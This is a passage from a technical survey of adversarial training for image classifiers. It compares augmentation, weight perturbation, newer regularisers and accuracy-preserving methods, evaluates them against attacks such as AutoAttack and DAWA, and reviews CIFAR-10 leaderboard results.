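| None | 42.27% | 49.74% | 7.5 points |
| Pad-and-crop | 53.66% | 54.44% | 0.8 points |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% | about 5 points |

Starting from pad-and-crop, switching to CutMix alone lowers robust accuracy by about 1.1 points, and adding weight averaging alone raises it by 0.8. Doing both raises it by 3.8 points, whereas the separate effects add up to a loss of about 0.3. Researchers who tested one change at a time would therefore reject CutMix. Clean accuracy is also higher with the combination, at 86.09% compared with 84.32% for weight averaging with pad-and-crop. Both techniques act only during training and produce an ordinary network, so the usual gradient attacks apply to it without special adaptation. CutMix and weight averaging are therefore a well-supported example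 of complementary methods.

Rebuffi and colleagues explain the interaction by treating weight averaging as an ensemble that needs little compute. Averaging the predictions of several networks helps when the networks are about equally good but make different mistakes. With pad-and-crop, robust overfitting makes the later networks in a run worse, so including them in the average hurts. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays level after the learning rate drops, and the networks still make different errors. Three snapshots from one CutMix run had nearly the same robust accuracy. On the 10,000 test images, each snapshot made an average of 888 errors that neither of the other two made.

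Two further experiments support this explanation. The first averaged the predictions of two separately trained networks. This raised robust accuracy by 3.82 points with CutMix, to 56.35%, but by only 1.25 points with pad-and-crop, to 55.69%. The single pad-and-crop network used for comparison seems to have had weight averaging, so the like-for-like gain may be nearer 2 points. The second experiment varied τ. Longer averages were always better with CutMix, but the best value with pad-and-crop was 0.9925, which averages over only about 130 updates. Longer averages included too many overfitted weights.

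The explanation still has gaps. Averaging weights is equivalent to averaging predictions only if the predictions are linear in the weights. Rebuffi and colleagues justify this assumption by citing Qin and colleagues on the local linearity of adversarially trained networks, but Qin and colleagues measured linearity in the pixels, not the weights. Also, overfitting should be worst without any augmentation, so averaging should help least there, but it helps most. This may be because early stopping then has to pick weights from the noisy phase before the learning rate drops, and averaging removes some of that noise.

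The type of augmentation matters too. With weight averaging, MixUp beat pad-and-crop by only 0.91 points, and it worked best when the blended images stayed close to the originals. CutMix and Cutout worked best with large patches, 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel-wide image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending images destroys the fine detail that robust networks need, while pasting a patch leaves the detail within each region intact.

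CutMix improved robust accuracy in all six architectures tested, but less in small ones. It raised robust accuracy by 3.6 points and clean accuracy by 2 points in a WideResNet-34-20, while in a ResNet-18 it raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6. It also added 2 points of robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, but only half a point on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. SVHN images often contain several digits, so pasting in a patch can make the label unclear.

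### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) proposed attacking the weights as well as the images. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, write the objective of this method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), as

min over θ of max over v in V of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

where v is a change to the weights and V is the set of changes allowed. One training step works as follows.

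1. Attack each image in the batch with PGD.
2. Keep the attacked images fixed and search for the small change v to the weights that raises their average loss most. All images in the batch share the same v.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the perturbed weights θ + v.
4. Remove v and use that gradient to update the original weights θ.

The second step makes training favour flat regions of the loss surface. Suppose a network has a single weight and the loss has two valleys, the first with a loss of 0.1 at the bottom and a curvature of 10, and the second with a loss of 0.3 and a curvature of 1. Plain training favours the first because its loss is lower. If v can move the weight by 0.5 from the bottom of a valley, the loss rises by half the curvature times 0.5². The worst-case loss is then 1.35 in the first valley and 0.425 in the second, so AWP favours the second.

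A flat valley should help on new images because their loss surface differs slightly from that of the training images. If the lowest point shifts a little, a network in a flat valley will still have a loss near the minimum, while one in a narrow valley may have a much higher loss. Flatness here is with respect to the weights, whereas in CURE and LLR it is with respect to the pixels.

In Jin and colleagues' comparison, adding AWP to TRADES raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.6% to 51.7% for a ResNet-18 and from 52.7% to 56.2% for a WideResNet-34-10. Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points in the smaller network and rose by 1 point in the larger one.

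AWP and weight averaging may overlap. Chen and colleagues, as reported by Rebuffi and colleagues, argue that weight averaging also works by finding flatter regions of the loss surface. If so, a network that already uses AWP has less to gain from averaging. But if averaging works mainly as an ensemble, their benefits could add up. Testing this would require the same four-way comparison that revealed the interaction with CutMix.

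### Regularisers from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods change the training loss. Jin and colleagues penalise correlations between weights, You and Lee replace the loss with an upper bound, and Liu and Ojha align the network's predictions on different versions of the same image. In *D2R*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a second network as a guide. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

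| Method and baseline | Network | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation penalty, added to TRADES | ResNet-18 | 48.6% → 49.5% | 82.89% → 84.15% | about 20% more time per pass |
| Quadratic bound, in PGD training | ResNet-18 | 48.33% → 49.91% | 81.53% → 80.24% | 13% more time |
| D2R, compared with LBGAT | WideResNet-34-10 | 52.23% → 54.65% | 88.22% → 85.68% | not reported |
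| RegMix, compared with FGSM-PGK | ResNet-18 | 49.51% → 49.86% | 81.58% → 80.08% | 95 passes instead of 110, with a slower loss |

These figures come without error bars or any measure of variation between random seeds. With 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point from sampling alone. Comparing two networks on the same images cancels some of this error, but differences between training runs add to it. RegMix's gain of 0.35 points is therefore weak evidence of an improvement.

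**The correlation penalty.** Jin and colleagues start from a theoretical bound on robust test error. The bound treats each weight as its trained value plus random noise, and it gets tighter as the noise in different weights becomes less correlated. The matrix needed to estimate these correlations would take up several terabytes for a layer with 1,000 units, so they approximate it with a much smaller matrix that records how the layer's inputs vary together, and penalise the squared entries of its normalised inverse. To save time, they apply the penalty only at the last layer. The theorem is more useful as motivation for the penalty than as an explanation of the results, because it assumes a Euclidean budget and most of their experiments use the max norm.

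Their tests with plain PGD training show again that less overfitting does not guarantee more robustness. As they raised the penalty strength from 0 to 0.3, the gap between training and test robust accuracy shrank from 9.56 to 5.12 points. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.1% with no penalty to 48.5% at a strength of 0.05, then fell to 46.5% at 0.3.

**The quadratic bound.** You and Lee use the fact that cross-entropy is a simple, convex function of the network's scores, even though it is a complicated function of the pixels. Let f be the vector of scores on the original image and Δ the change in the scores under attack. A second-order expansion, with the largest possible curvature of ½, gives

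L(f + Δ) ≤ L(f) + Δ·∇L(f) + ¼‖Δ‖²

Training minimises the right-hand side instead of the loss on the attacked image. The bound can be very tight. In the two-class linear example with ε = 0.3, the attack raises the loss from 0.371 to 0.744. If the model splits its score evenly between the two classes, the three terms of the bound are 0.371, 0.279 and 0.101, which add up to 0.751.

The last term penalises any change in the scores, much as TRADES penalises any change in the predicted probabilities. Plain TRADES did better in the same comparison, with 50.16% robust and 82.11% clean accuracy, but it took 3.50 hours to train, compared with 2.64 for the quadratic bound. You and Lee also tested a version that gradually returns to the usual loss during training. With PGD, it reached 49.02% robust accuracy and raised clean accuracy to 82.78%.

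The bound was also meant to improve one-step training, but its effect varied by method. It raised robust accuracy by 4.3 points for FGSM-CKPT, which scored only 37.22% without it, and by 1.8 points for N-FGSM, which scored 45.17%. It made almost no difference to the two strongest one-step methods it was combined with, which scored 48.41% and 47.75% without it. With one-step training from random starts, it lowered robust accuracy from 43.34% to 38.48%. You and Lee suggest that the random-start attack finds poor alterations, so the bound smooths the loss in the wrong places.

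D2R builds on LBGAT, which trains two networks together. A small guide network learns from unaltered images, and the target network learns to give the same output on an attacked image as the guide gives on the original. Liu and colleagues add a second measure of disagreement between these outputs (the KL divergence, which compares probabilities) and a term that aligns the two networks on unaltered images. They also use both networks to generate the attacks.

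Much of D2R's gain came with a loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight of the new disagreement term from 0 to 30 increased robust accuracy from 52.80% to 53.87% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.35% to 85.87%. Strengthening the alignment on unaltered images added another 0.17 points of robust accuracy, and generating the attacks jointly added 0.61. TRADES is a fairer baseline than LBGAT because its clean accuracy in the D2R paper's table, 85.72%, is almost the same as D2R's. D2R's lead in robust accuracy is 2.4 points over LBGAT and 1.25 points over TRADES, which reaches 53.40%.

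**RegMix.** Liu and Ojha build RegMix on FGSM-PGK, which starts each attack from alterations found in earlier passes and penalises the squared difference between the network's outputs at the start and end of the attack. RegMix replaces this penalty with two KL divergences, one in each direction and with unequal weights, and adds a third that pulls the prediction on the attacked image towards the prediction on the original. The third term added only 0.13 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 1.35 points.

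Liu and Ojha conclude that RegMix also protects better against alterations larger than those used in training, but their WideResNet-34-10 results do not support this under AutoAttack, the stronger test. At a budget of 16/255, RegMix beat FGSM-PGK by 1.25 points under ten-step PGD but was 0.2 points behind under AutoAttack.

### Which gains add up

Jin and colleagues ran the correlation penalty and AWP separately and together, so their results show directly how the two interact. The table gives the gain in robust accuracy over TRADES under AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10, with 100 classes.

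| Dataset and network | Correlation penalty alone | AWP alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains in the first row and more than the sum in the last. In the middle row, the combination is slightly less robust than AWP alone, although it did 1.45 points better under 20-step PGD. AWP gives a larger gain than the correlation penalty in every case. The penalty may improve on AWP alone, but the differences are too small and inconsistent to tell without repeated runs.

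The quadratic bound and TRADES look more like substitutes, since both discourage the network's output from changing under attack. You and Lee did not combine them because the bound replaces the cross-entropy loss on the attacked image, which TRADES does not use. The repairs for one-step training also overlap. Once a better starting point for the attack has made one-step training strong, adding the bound improves it little.

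Augmentation gives some of the same benefit as training on synthetic images from image generators. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reports that CutMix raised the previous best robust accuracy by 2.93 points and synthetic images raised it by 6.44, but the two together raised it by only 7.06. Both reduce robust overfitting, so adding one helps less when the other is already in use.

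Differences in training settings make comparisons between papers unreliable. The same basic methods scored differently under AutoAttack when different teams trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Jin and colleagues | You and Lee | Liu and Ojha |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.1% | 48.33% | 48.93% |
| TRADES | 48.6% | 50.16% | not tested |

The results for PGD training differ by 1.8 points, more than any of the newer regularisers gained on a ResNet-18 in the earlier table. The teams used somewhat different versions of the architecture and different schedules. For example, Jin and colleagues trained for 200 passes and You and Lee for 100. A new method can therefore appear better than the baseline because its designers chose better settings for it.

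The evidence that D2R and RegMix add protection is the weakest, because neither team tested its method in combination with the strongest alternatives. On a WideResNet-34-10, D2R reached 54.65% and RegMix reached 53.04%. On the same architecture, AWP with TRADES reached 56.2% in Jin and colleagues' tests, and CutMix with weight averaging reached 58.09% in Rebuffi and colleagues' tests. Part of CutMix's lead may come from Rebuffi and colleagues' longer training and smoother activation function. Even so, D2R and RegMix have so far improved on baselines that older, simpler additions already beat.

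## Experiments that try to keep clean accuracy

Most of the regularisers in the previous section were designed to raise robust accuracy. Other methods try to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. Some of their designers claim a better compromise between clean and robust accuracy, and others claim to have resolved the conflict between the two. Showing that the conflict is gone would require a network that matches the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained one with the same architecture and data, and that stays robust under an attack designed for the new method.

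### Smaller budgets and variable budgets

The simplest way to keep clean accuracy is to train against a weaker attack. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several perturbation budgets and tested each network at every budget with 20-step PGD.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 | Robust at 8/255 |
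|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.09% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| Budget of 2/255 | 91.11% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| Budget of 4/255 | 88.51% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| Budget of 8/255 | 84.07% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| Random budget | 87.59% | 78.58% | 67.01% | 39.21% |
| TCN (told the budget) | 93.85% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |

Halving the perturbation budget used in training from 8/255 to 4/255 raises clean accuracy by 4.4 points and lowers robust accuracy at 8/255 by 6.5 points. Anyone can make this trade-off by changing one number, so a new method has to beat the whole range of networks trained with different budgets. Hou and Liu cite a finding by Gowal and colleagues that adjusting the budget gives compromises comparable to those of more elaborate losses such as TRADES.

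The last row is a single network, the Threat Conditional Network (TCN), which receives the budget as an extra input. A small side network turns ε into a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel of the internal features F, which become

(1 + Γ(ε)) · F + B(ε)

Each training step draws a perturbation budget at random, choosing zero more often than any other value. It then attacks the image within that budget and gives the network the budget as an extra input. Adding this input increases the number of parameters by 4.6%, whereas the usual alternative is to store a separate network for each budget.

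TCN comes within 1.3 points of the ordinary network on clean images and has the highest robust accuracy at 8/255. But these results come from different settings of the network, which receives a budget of 0 in the first column and 8/255 in the last. TCN makes it easy to change the compromise between clean and robust accuracy, but an operator still has to choose a setting without knowing whether someone has altered the image. Hou and Liu report that TCN transfers well when the stated budget is wrong, although the table does not show 93.85% clean and 45.16% robust accuracy at any one setting. TCN also failed to match the specialised networks in some tests. For a WideResNet-28-10 on Tiny ImageNet, it had 21.82% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for a network trained at that budget.

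### Setting the distance image by image

A fixed budget demands the same margin for every image, including images that lie close to another class. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, replaced the fixed budget with each image's own current margin. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training minimises

sum over correct images of max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β · sum over misclassified images of L(x)

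where d(x) is the margin of image x and d_max is the margin beyond which further growth earns nothing. Misclassified images receive only ordinary training, because they have no correct prediction to protect.

d(x) is the result of a search, so it has no simple gradient, but Ding and colleagues proved that training does not need to compute one. Let δ\* be the smallest change to x that changes the predicted label. At x + δ\*, the correct class and its strongest rival have equal scores. Lowering the loss at that point moves it back to the correct side, so the nearest boundary is then further from x, provided that the step is small enough and δ\* is unique. One training step on a correctly classified image works as follows:

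1. Attack the image with PGD at a starting budget.
2. Keep the direction of the alteration and use bisection to find the length at which the label flips.
3. If that length is below d_max, change the weights to lower the cross-entropy at the point where the label flips.

In the linear example, with w = (2, −1) and x = (0.5, 0.2), the smallest max-norm change that reaches the boundary moves x to (0.233, 0.467), where the score is zero. A gradient step at that point with learning rate 1 raises the margin from 0.267 to 0.314. For a deep network, step 2 searches along only one direction, so the distance it finds can be larger than the true margin.

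Ding and colleagues reported that MMA matched the best networks trained at carefully chosen budgets and was much less sensitive to its settings. Later comparisons at a budget of 8/255 are less favourable. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) lists an MMA-trained WideResNet-34-10 with 87.80% clean accuracy and 43.10% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The same table gives 87.66% and 52.65% for PGD training with weight averaging. The figures come from papers with different training settings, but a gap of 9.5 points at almost equal clean accuracy is large. Part of the gap may arise because MMA aims for a high average margin, and margins well above 8/255 raise that average without improving robust accuracy at 8/255.

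Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, argue that adversarial training pushes the boundary further than necessary in some directions. Their helper-based adversarial training (HAT) adds a third example for each image x. If the attack finds the alteration r, the helper example is x + 2r, labelled with whatever an ordinarily trained network predicts for x + r. The usual robust loss keeps x and x + r in the correct class, while the helper example pulls the boundary back towards them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, list a HAT-trained ResNet-18 with 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for PGD training in their own tests. HAT therefore seems to improve both clean and robust accuracy over plain PGD training, although its clean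 accuracy is still about ten points below that of the ordinary ResNet-18 in the earlier table.

Researchers disagree about what to do with images close to the boundary. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, would give them priority. They calculated how fast the boundary moves relative to each image during training. Let φ be the correct score minus the best wrong score, and x̂ the boundary point nearest to the image. When the weights change at rate θ̇, the boundary moves away from the image at speed

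∇_θφ(x̂) · θ̇ / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖

Dividing the rate at which φ rises at the old boundary point by the slope converts that rise into a distance. "Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness" reports that adversarial training moved the boundary away from some vulnerable images and closer to others. Its method, dynamics-aware robust training (DyART), directly optimizes the margins, rewarding increases in small ones more than in large ones.

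GAIRAT gives images near the decision boundary more weight in the loss. In the table compiled by Wang and colleagues, it has 83.22% clean accuracy but only 33.35% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Plain PGD training has about the same clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy is 13 points higher.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) supports the opposite policy of training on such images with smaller perturbations. In one experiment, the selected training images were those that the network classified correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 could flip. Lowering the training perturbation for these images from 8/255 to 0.8/255, or to zero, hardly changed the network's robust accuracy, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Lowering it for all the other images severely reduced robustness. This would be expected if the selected images had little chance of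 reaching a margin of 8/255 anyway. As with the island of class 1 data, moving the boundary to protect them reduces accuracy elsewhere and adds little robustness.

The benefit of smaller margins also depends on the dataset. In the same paper's CIFAR-100 results, PGD training reaches 56.56% clean and 25.02% robust accuracy, HAT reaches 59.19% and 23.75%, and MMA reaches 60.60% and 18.40%. HAT and MMA both improve on PGD training's clean accuracy but are less robust, and MMA loses more robust accuracy than it gains in clean accuracy.

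### Changing the training target

Other methods change what the network is trained to output for an attacked image. Three papers on such methods, all with Yanyun Wang as first author, report the same baseline, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results of adding each method to that baseline, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 8/255. All figures are averages of three runs.

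| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| With Robust Perception (2025) | 83.20% | 48.00% |
| With Robust Alignment (2026) | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| With dummy classes (2024) | 88.81% | 58.61% |

Hou and Liu's ordinary ResNet-18 reached 95.09% on the same dataset. The training settings differ, so the comparison is approximate. Robust Perception and Robust Alignment slightly improve the trade-off, but they recover less than one percentage point of the roughly 12-point gap in clean accuracy.

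Wang and Liu base Robust Perception on a measurement of how much an attack changes a network's scores. In an ordinary network, successful attacks changed the scores more than failed ones. After adversarial training, successful attacks changed the scores less than failed ones. Wang and Liu conclude that the network has learned the successfully attacked images too well, so that it treats the alterations as noise and the boundary ends up too close to the images.

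A simpler explanation is that an image whose correct class scores slightly above the next class needs only a small change in its scores to be misclassified. Wang and Liu also sorted the images by whether the final prediction was correct, so they counted images that the network misclassified before any attack as successful attacks. Judging by their reported accuracies, these images make up about a third of the successes, and they need no change in scores.

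Robust Perception adds a penalty to the usual adversarial loss. Let x′ be the attacked image, x̃ the image a fraction α of the way from x to x′, and z the network's scores. The loss is

L(x′, y) + λ · ‖ (z(x̃) − z(x))/α − (z(x′) − z(x̃))/(1 − α) ‖²

up to a constant factor in the penalty. Suppose that α is ½ and that one score falls from 4 on the original image to 3 at the halfway point and 0 on the attacked image. The two terms are −2 and −6, and the squared difference is 16. If the score at the halfway point were 2, the penalty would be zero.

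The penalty favours scores that change linearly between the two images. It is also zero when the scores do not change at all, so it does not directly correct the excessive consistency that Wang and Liu blame. It is closer to the flatness penalties CURE and LLR, applied to the scores and added to adversarial training. The results give some evidence that flatness penalties complement adversarial training, though Wang and Liu did not test the penalty alone.

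The gains are uneven. With TRADES, clean accuracy rose by 0.35 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.15. With MART, a method that treats misclassified images differently, clean accuracy fell from 77.93% to 75.44% and robust accuracy rose by 0.33 points. Wang and Liu also added Robust Perception to ReBAT, a stronger method that uses weight averaging, which raised a PreActResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.63% and its robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.00%. The later Robust Alignment paper reports almost no gain for the same kind of combination, with 82.27% clean and 50.75% robust accuracy.

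Robust Alignment rests on a related diagnosis. Wang and colleagues argue that fully perturbed images near the boundary make it needlessly complicated, so that similar images end up with very different internal features. Their method uses smaller perturbations for those images, as in the experiment above, and adds a consistency term. Take two randomly augmented copies of an image, a and b, and their attacked versions a′ and b′. The term is

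ℓ( f(λa′ + (1 − λ)b′), λf(a) + (1 − λ)f(b) )

where f is the network's prediction and ℓ measures the difference between its two arguments. The prediction on a blend of the attacked copies should match the same blend of the predictions on the unattacked copies. For very small perturbations and a smooth network, Wang and colleagues showed that this penalises second and higher derivatives but leaves the slope free, so Robust Alignment also favours local linearity.

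Its advantage shrinks as the attack gets stronger. Robust accuracy rose from 50.34% to 53.50% under 100-step PGD, but by only 1.2 points under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack gain is still about three times the larger of the two reported spreads between runs, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Adding Robust Alignment to ReBAT raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and robust accuracy by 0.9 points. Robust Perception and Robust Alignment both produce networks with the usual structure, so AutoAttack can target their predictions directly, while networks with dummy classes have to be tested with a different attack.

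Wang and colleagues introduced dummy classes after finding that four adversarial training methods failed on largely the same images. For more than 80% of the test images, either all four networks withstood the attack or all four failed, and up to 40% of the attacked images always fooled them. Wang and colleagues argue that it is too strict to require an altered image to belong to the same class as the original. They therefore give each of the C classes a dummy partner, so the network has 2C outputs, and minimise

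α · L(x; β₁ on y, 1 − β₁ on its dummy) + (1 − α) · L(x′; 1 − β₂ on y, β₂ on its dummy)

Here "β₁ on y" means the target gives class y a probability of β₁. The classifier should mostly assign unaltered images to the real class and attacked images to its dummy. At test time, it replaces any dummy prediction with the corresponding real class.

This method, DUCAT, appeared to raise clean accuracy by 5.9 points and robust accuracy by 11.9. A simpler version assigned unaltered images entirely to the real class and attacked images entirely to the dummy class. Its results were a warning sign, because its accuracy was very high under ten-step PGD but collapsed under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues took this as a reason to use mixed targets.

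The mixed targets also failed once researchers designed an attack for them. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, point out that a standard attack only tries to push some other score above that of the true class. The dummy partner is the easiest one to raise, and the classifier then converts the dummy prediction back into the correct answer. A successful attack has to push a different class above both, which requires

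max(z_y, z_dummy) − (highest other score) < 0

DAWA lowers the scores of the true class and its dummy together. It gives the true class a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−c(z_y − z_dummy))), where c is a positive constant, and gives the dummy the remaining weight, so the score that is currently higher counts more.

| Network with dummy classes | AutoAttack | DAWA, strongest version | Same training without dummy classes, AutoAttack |
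|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 58.61% | 29.52% | 46.74% |
| MART | 50.18% | 39.83% | 46.70% |
| Consistency training | 57.18% | 31.32% | 47.72% |

Under DAWA, every network with dummy classes had lower robust accuracy than one trained by the same method without them. For PGD training, an apparent gain of 12 points became a loss of 17. Clean accuracy is still higher with dummy classes, at 88.81%. But Hou and Liu's network trained at a budget of 4/255 had almost the same clean accuracy, 88.51%, and its robust accuracy under PGD was 36.57%. AutoAttack would lower that last figure somewhat, but a smaller training budget probably still gives a better compromise than dummy classes, without any new mechanism.

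### Keeping parts of an ordinary network

Adversarial training can start from an accurate network and leave most of its weights unchanged, instead of changing the target. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* ranks a pretrained network's weights by the size of their gradients during a short period of adversarial training, then trains only the top 5%. In ViT-B, an image transformer, these weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size. Under each of four attacks, training only these weights gave higher robust accuracy than training the whole network.

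However, robustness and clean accuracy seem to depend on some of the same weights. Setting the top 5% of weights in an adversarially trained ViT-B to zero cut robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70% and clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. Changing only these weights can therefore still affect clean accuracy.

Mixed classifiers keep the whole ordinary network and run it alongside a robust one. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, average the two networks' predicted probabilities:

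p(x) = (1 − a) · p_accurate(x) + a · p_robust(x)

This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose that the robust network has weight a = 0.6 and that an attack on a photograph of a dog makes the accurate network give cat a probability of 1. If the robust network gives dog 0.90 and cat 0.05, the mixture gives dog 0.54 and cat 0.43, so the prediction stays correct. On an unaltered photograph of another dog, suppose the robust network wrongly favors cat, with 0.50 to dog's 0.35. If the accurate network gives dog 0.98, the mixture gives dog 0.60, which corrects the robust network's mistake.

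The weights also determine whether the accurate network can override the robust one. In the worst case, where the accurate network gives a wrong class a probability of 1, the mixture keeps the robust network's prediction only if the robust network gives that class a probability more than (1 − a)/a above every other class. With a = 0.6 the necessary lead is 0.67, and with a = 0.5 or less no lead is large enough. Adaptive smoothing adds a third network that detects signs of an attack and adjusts a for each image, but this gives an attacker another component to target.

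MixedNUTS (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does not train the networks further. It transforms their scores with a function that has only three adjustable parameters, chosen to widen the gap between the robust network's confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, and then mixes the probabilities. The table compares both methods with the robust network they use, a WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255.

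| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network alone | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |

Adaptive smoothing gains 10 points of clean accuracy and loses 4 points of robust accuracy. MixedNUTS gains 7.9 points and loses 0.9, a far better trade-off than using a smaller training budget on CIFAR-10. Both teams tested their mixtures with attacks adapted to those mixtures, which makes these results more credible than the original results for dummy classes.

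Both mixtures are still less robust than the robust network alone, so they also trade some robustness for clean accuracy. Their accurate network was also trained on a much larger set of photographs, so part of the gain in clean accuracy comes from extra data. A fair test of whether mixing itself helps would compare the mixture with a single robust network trained on the same data and using as much computation per prediction.

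## What leaderboards show about cost, data and scale

Adversarially trained networks have become much more robust since 2017, but they are also larger and are trained on far more images. RobustBench records this progress on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each team chose its own network, data and training settings, so the rankings show which combinations worked well but not how much each choice contributed.

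### The entries over time

The table lists selected entries from an April 2026 copy of RobustBench. A name such as WideResNet-70-16 means that the network is 70 layers deep and 16 times as wide as a narrow standard design. "Outside images" come from sources other than CIFAR-10, and generated images come from a model trained to imitate CIFAR-10.

| Year | Network | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
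|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | outside images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | outside images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | outside images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

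The first row is the original method of Mądry and colleagues, and the second is TRADES. The last is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Between the first row and the last, robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points and clean accuracy by 6.5.

Only about half of the gain in robust accuracy is available without additional training images. The best entry that lists no outside or generated images has 58.09% robust accuracy. RobustBench's "extra data" column does not count generated images, so filtering for entries without extra data still leaves the network trained on 300 million generated images at the top.

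Some teams submitted several networks from the same paper, which allows closer comparisons. In one 2020 paper, adding outside images to the training of a WideResNet-70-16 raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%. In a 2021 paper, three networks were each trained with 100 million generated images, and robust accuracy was 58.50% for a PreActResNet-18, 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16. These comparisons suggest that more data and larger networks each help, although the teams may have changed other settings between networks.

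Image quality also seems to matter. In 2023, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million images from a better generator reached 67.31%, almost four points more than the 2021 network, which had the same architecture but was trained with five times as many images. The two results come from different papers, so the training recipe could explain part of the difference.

The leaderboard has no newer record. *VanillaBench*, which covers every adversarially trained model on the leaderboard, reported in July 2026 that the newest was from 2024. The clearest later claim comes from Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*. They add random noise to each image and then smooth it with an edge-preserving filter, during both training and testing. They report that their best adversarially trained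 network with this preprocessing would rank second under AutoAttack and third overall, with about 35% of the leading defences' training computation.

RobustBench does not accept defences that use randomness, and Stalder and colleagues' results show why. For a small WideResNet-28-4, their preprocessing raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 58.28% to 67.24%. Accuracy fell to 62.36% when the attack averaged its gradients over many draws of the noise, so more than half of the apparent gain came from using an attack unsuited to a random defence. The remaining four points are a sizeable gain for a step that takes little compute, if they hold up against other teams' attacks.

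### How additional images enter training

Adversarial training treats additional images like any others once they have labels. An ordinary classifier can label unlabelled photographs, as in the robust self-training that Raghunathan and colleagues analysed. A generator can produce images of a requested class, which then serves as the label.

The recent entries use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then create new images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, point out that the usual recipe trains the diffusion model without additional real data. All of the model's information about the classes therefore comes from CIFAR-10.

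Generated images help, even though the generator learned from the same originals as the classifier, because adversarially trained networks overfit those originals badly. A network trained on the same 50,000 images hundreds of times can memorise how to resist attacks on each of them, which is much harder when nearly every image is new. The generated images fill in some of the variation between the originals, so the network has to learn boundaries that also work for images outside its training set.

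Bartoldson and colleagues tested how far generated images can replace real ones. They trained their best network on one real image for every seven generated ones. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.27% on clean images, which beat the 2023 entry in the table. So the classifier can be trained without the original images, although training the generator still requires them.

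Huang and colleagues use the diffusion model as a teacher as well as a source of images. They feed a slightly noisy copy of each training image to the frozen diffusion model, record its internal features, and train the classifier to produce similar features for the attacked image. The loss is

L_AT − λ · cos( g(h(x′)), h_diffusion )

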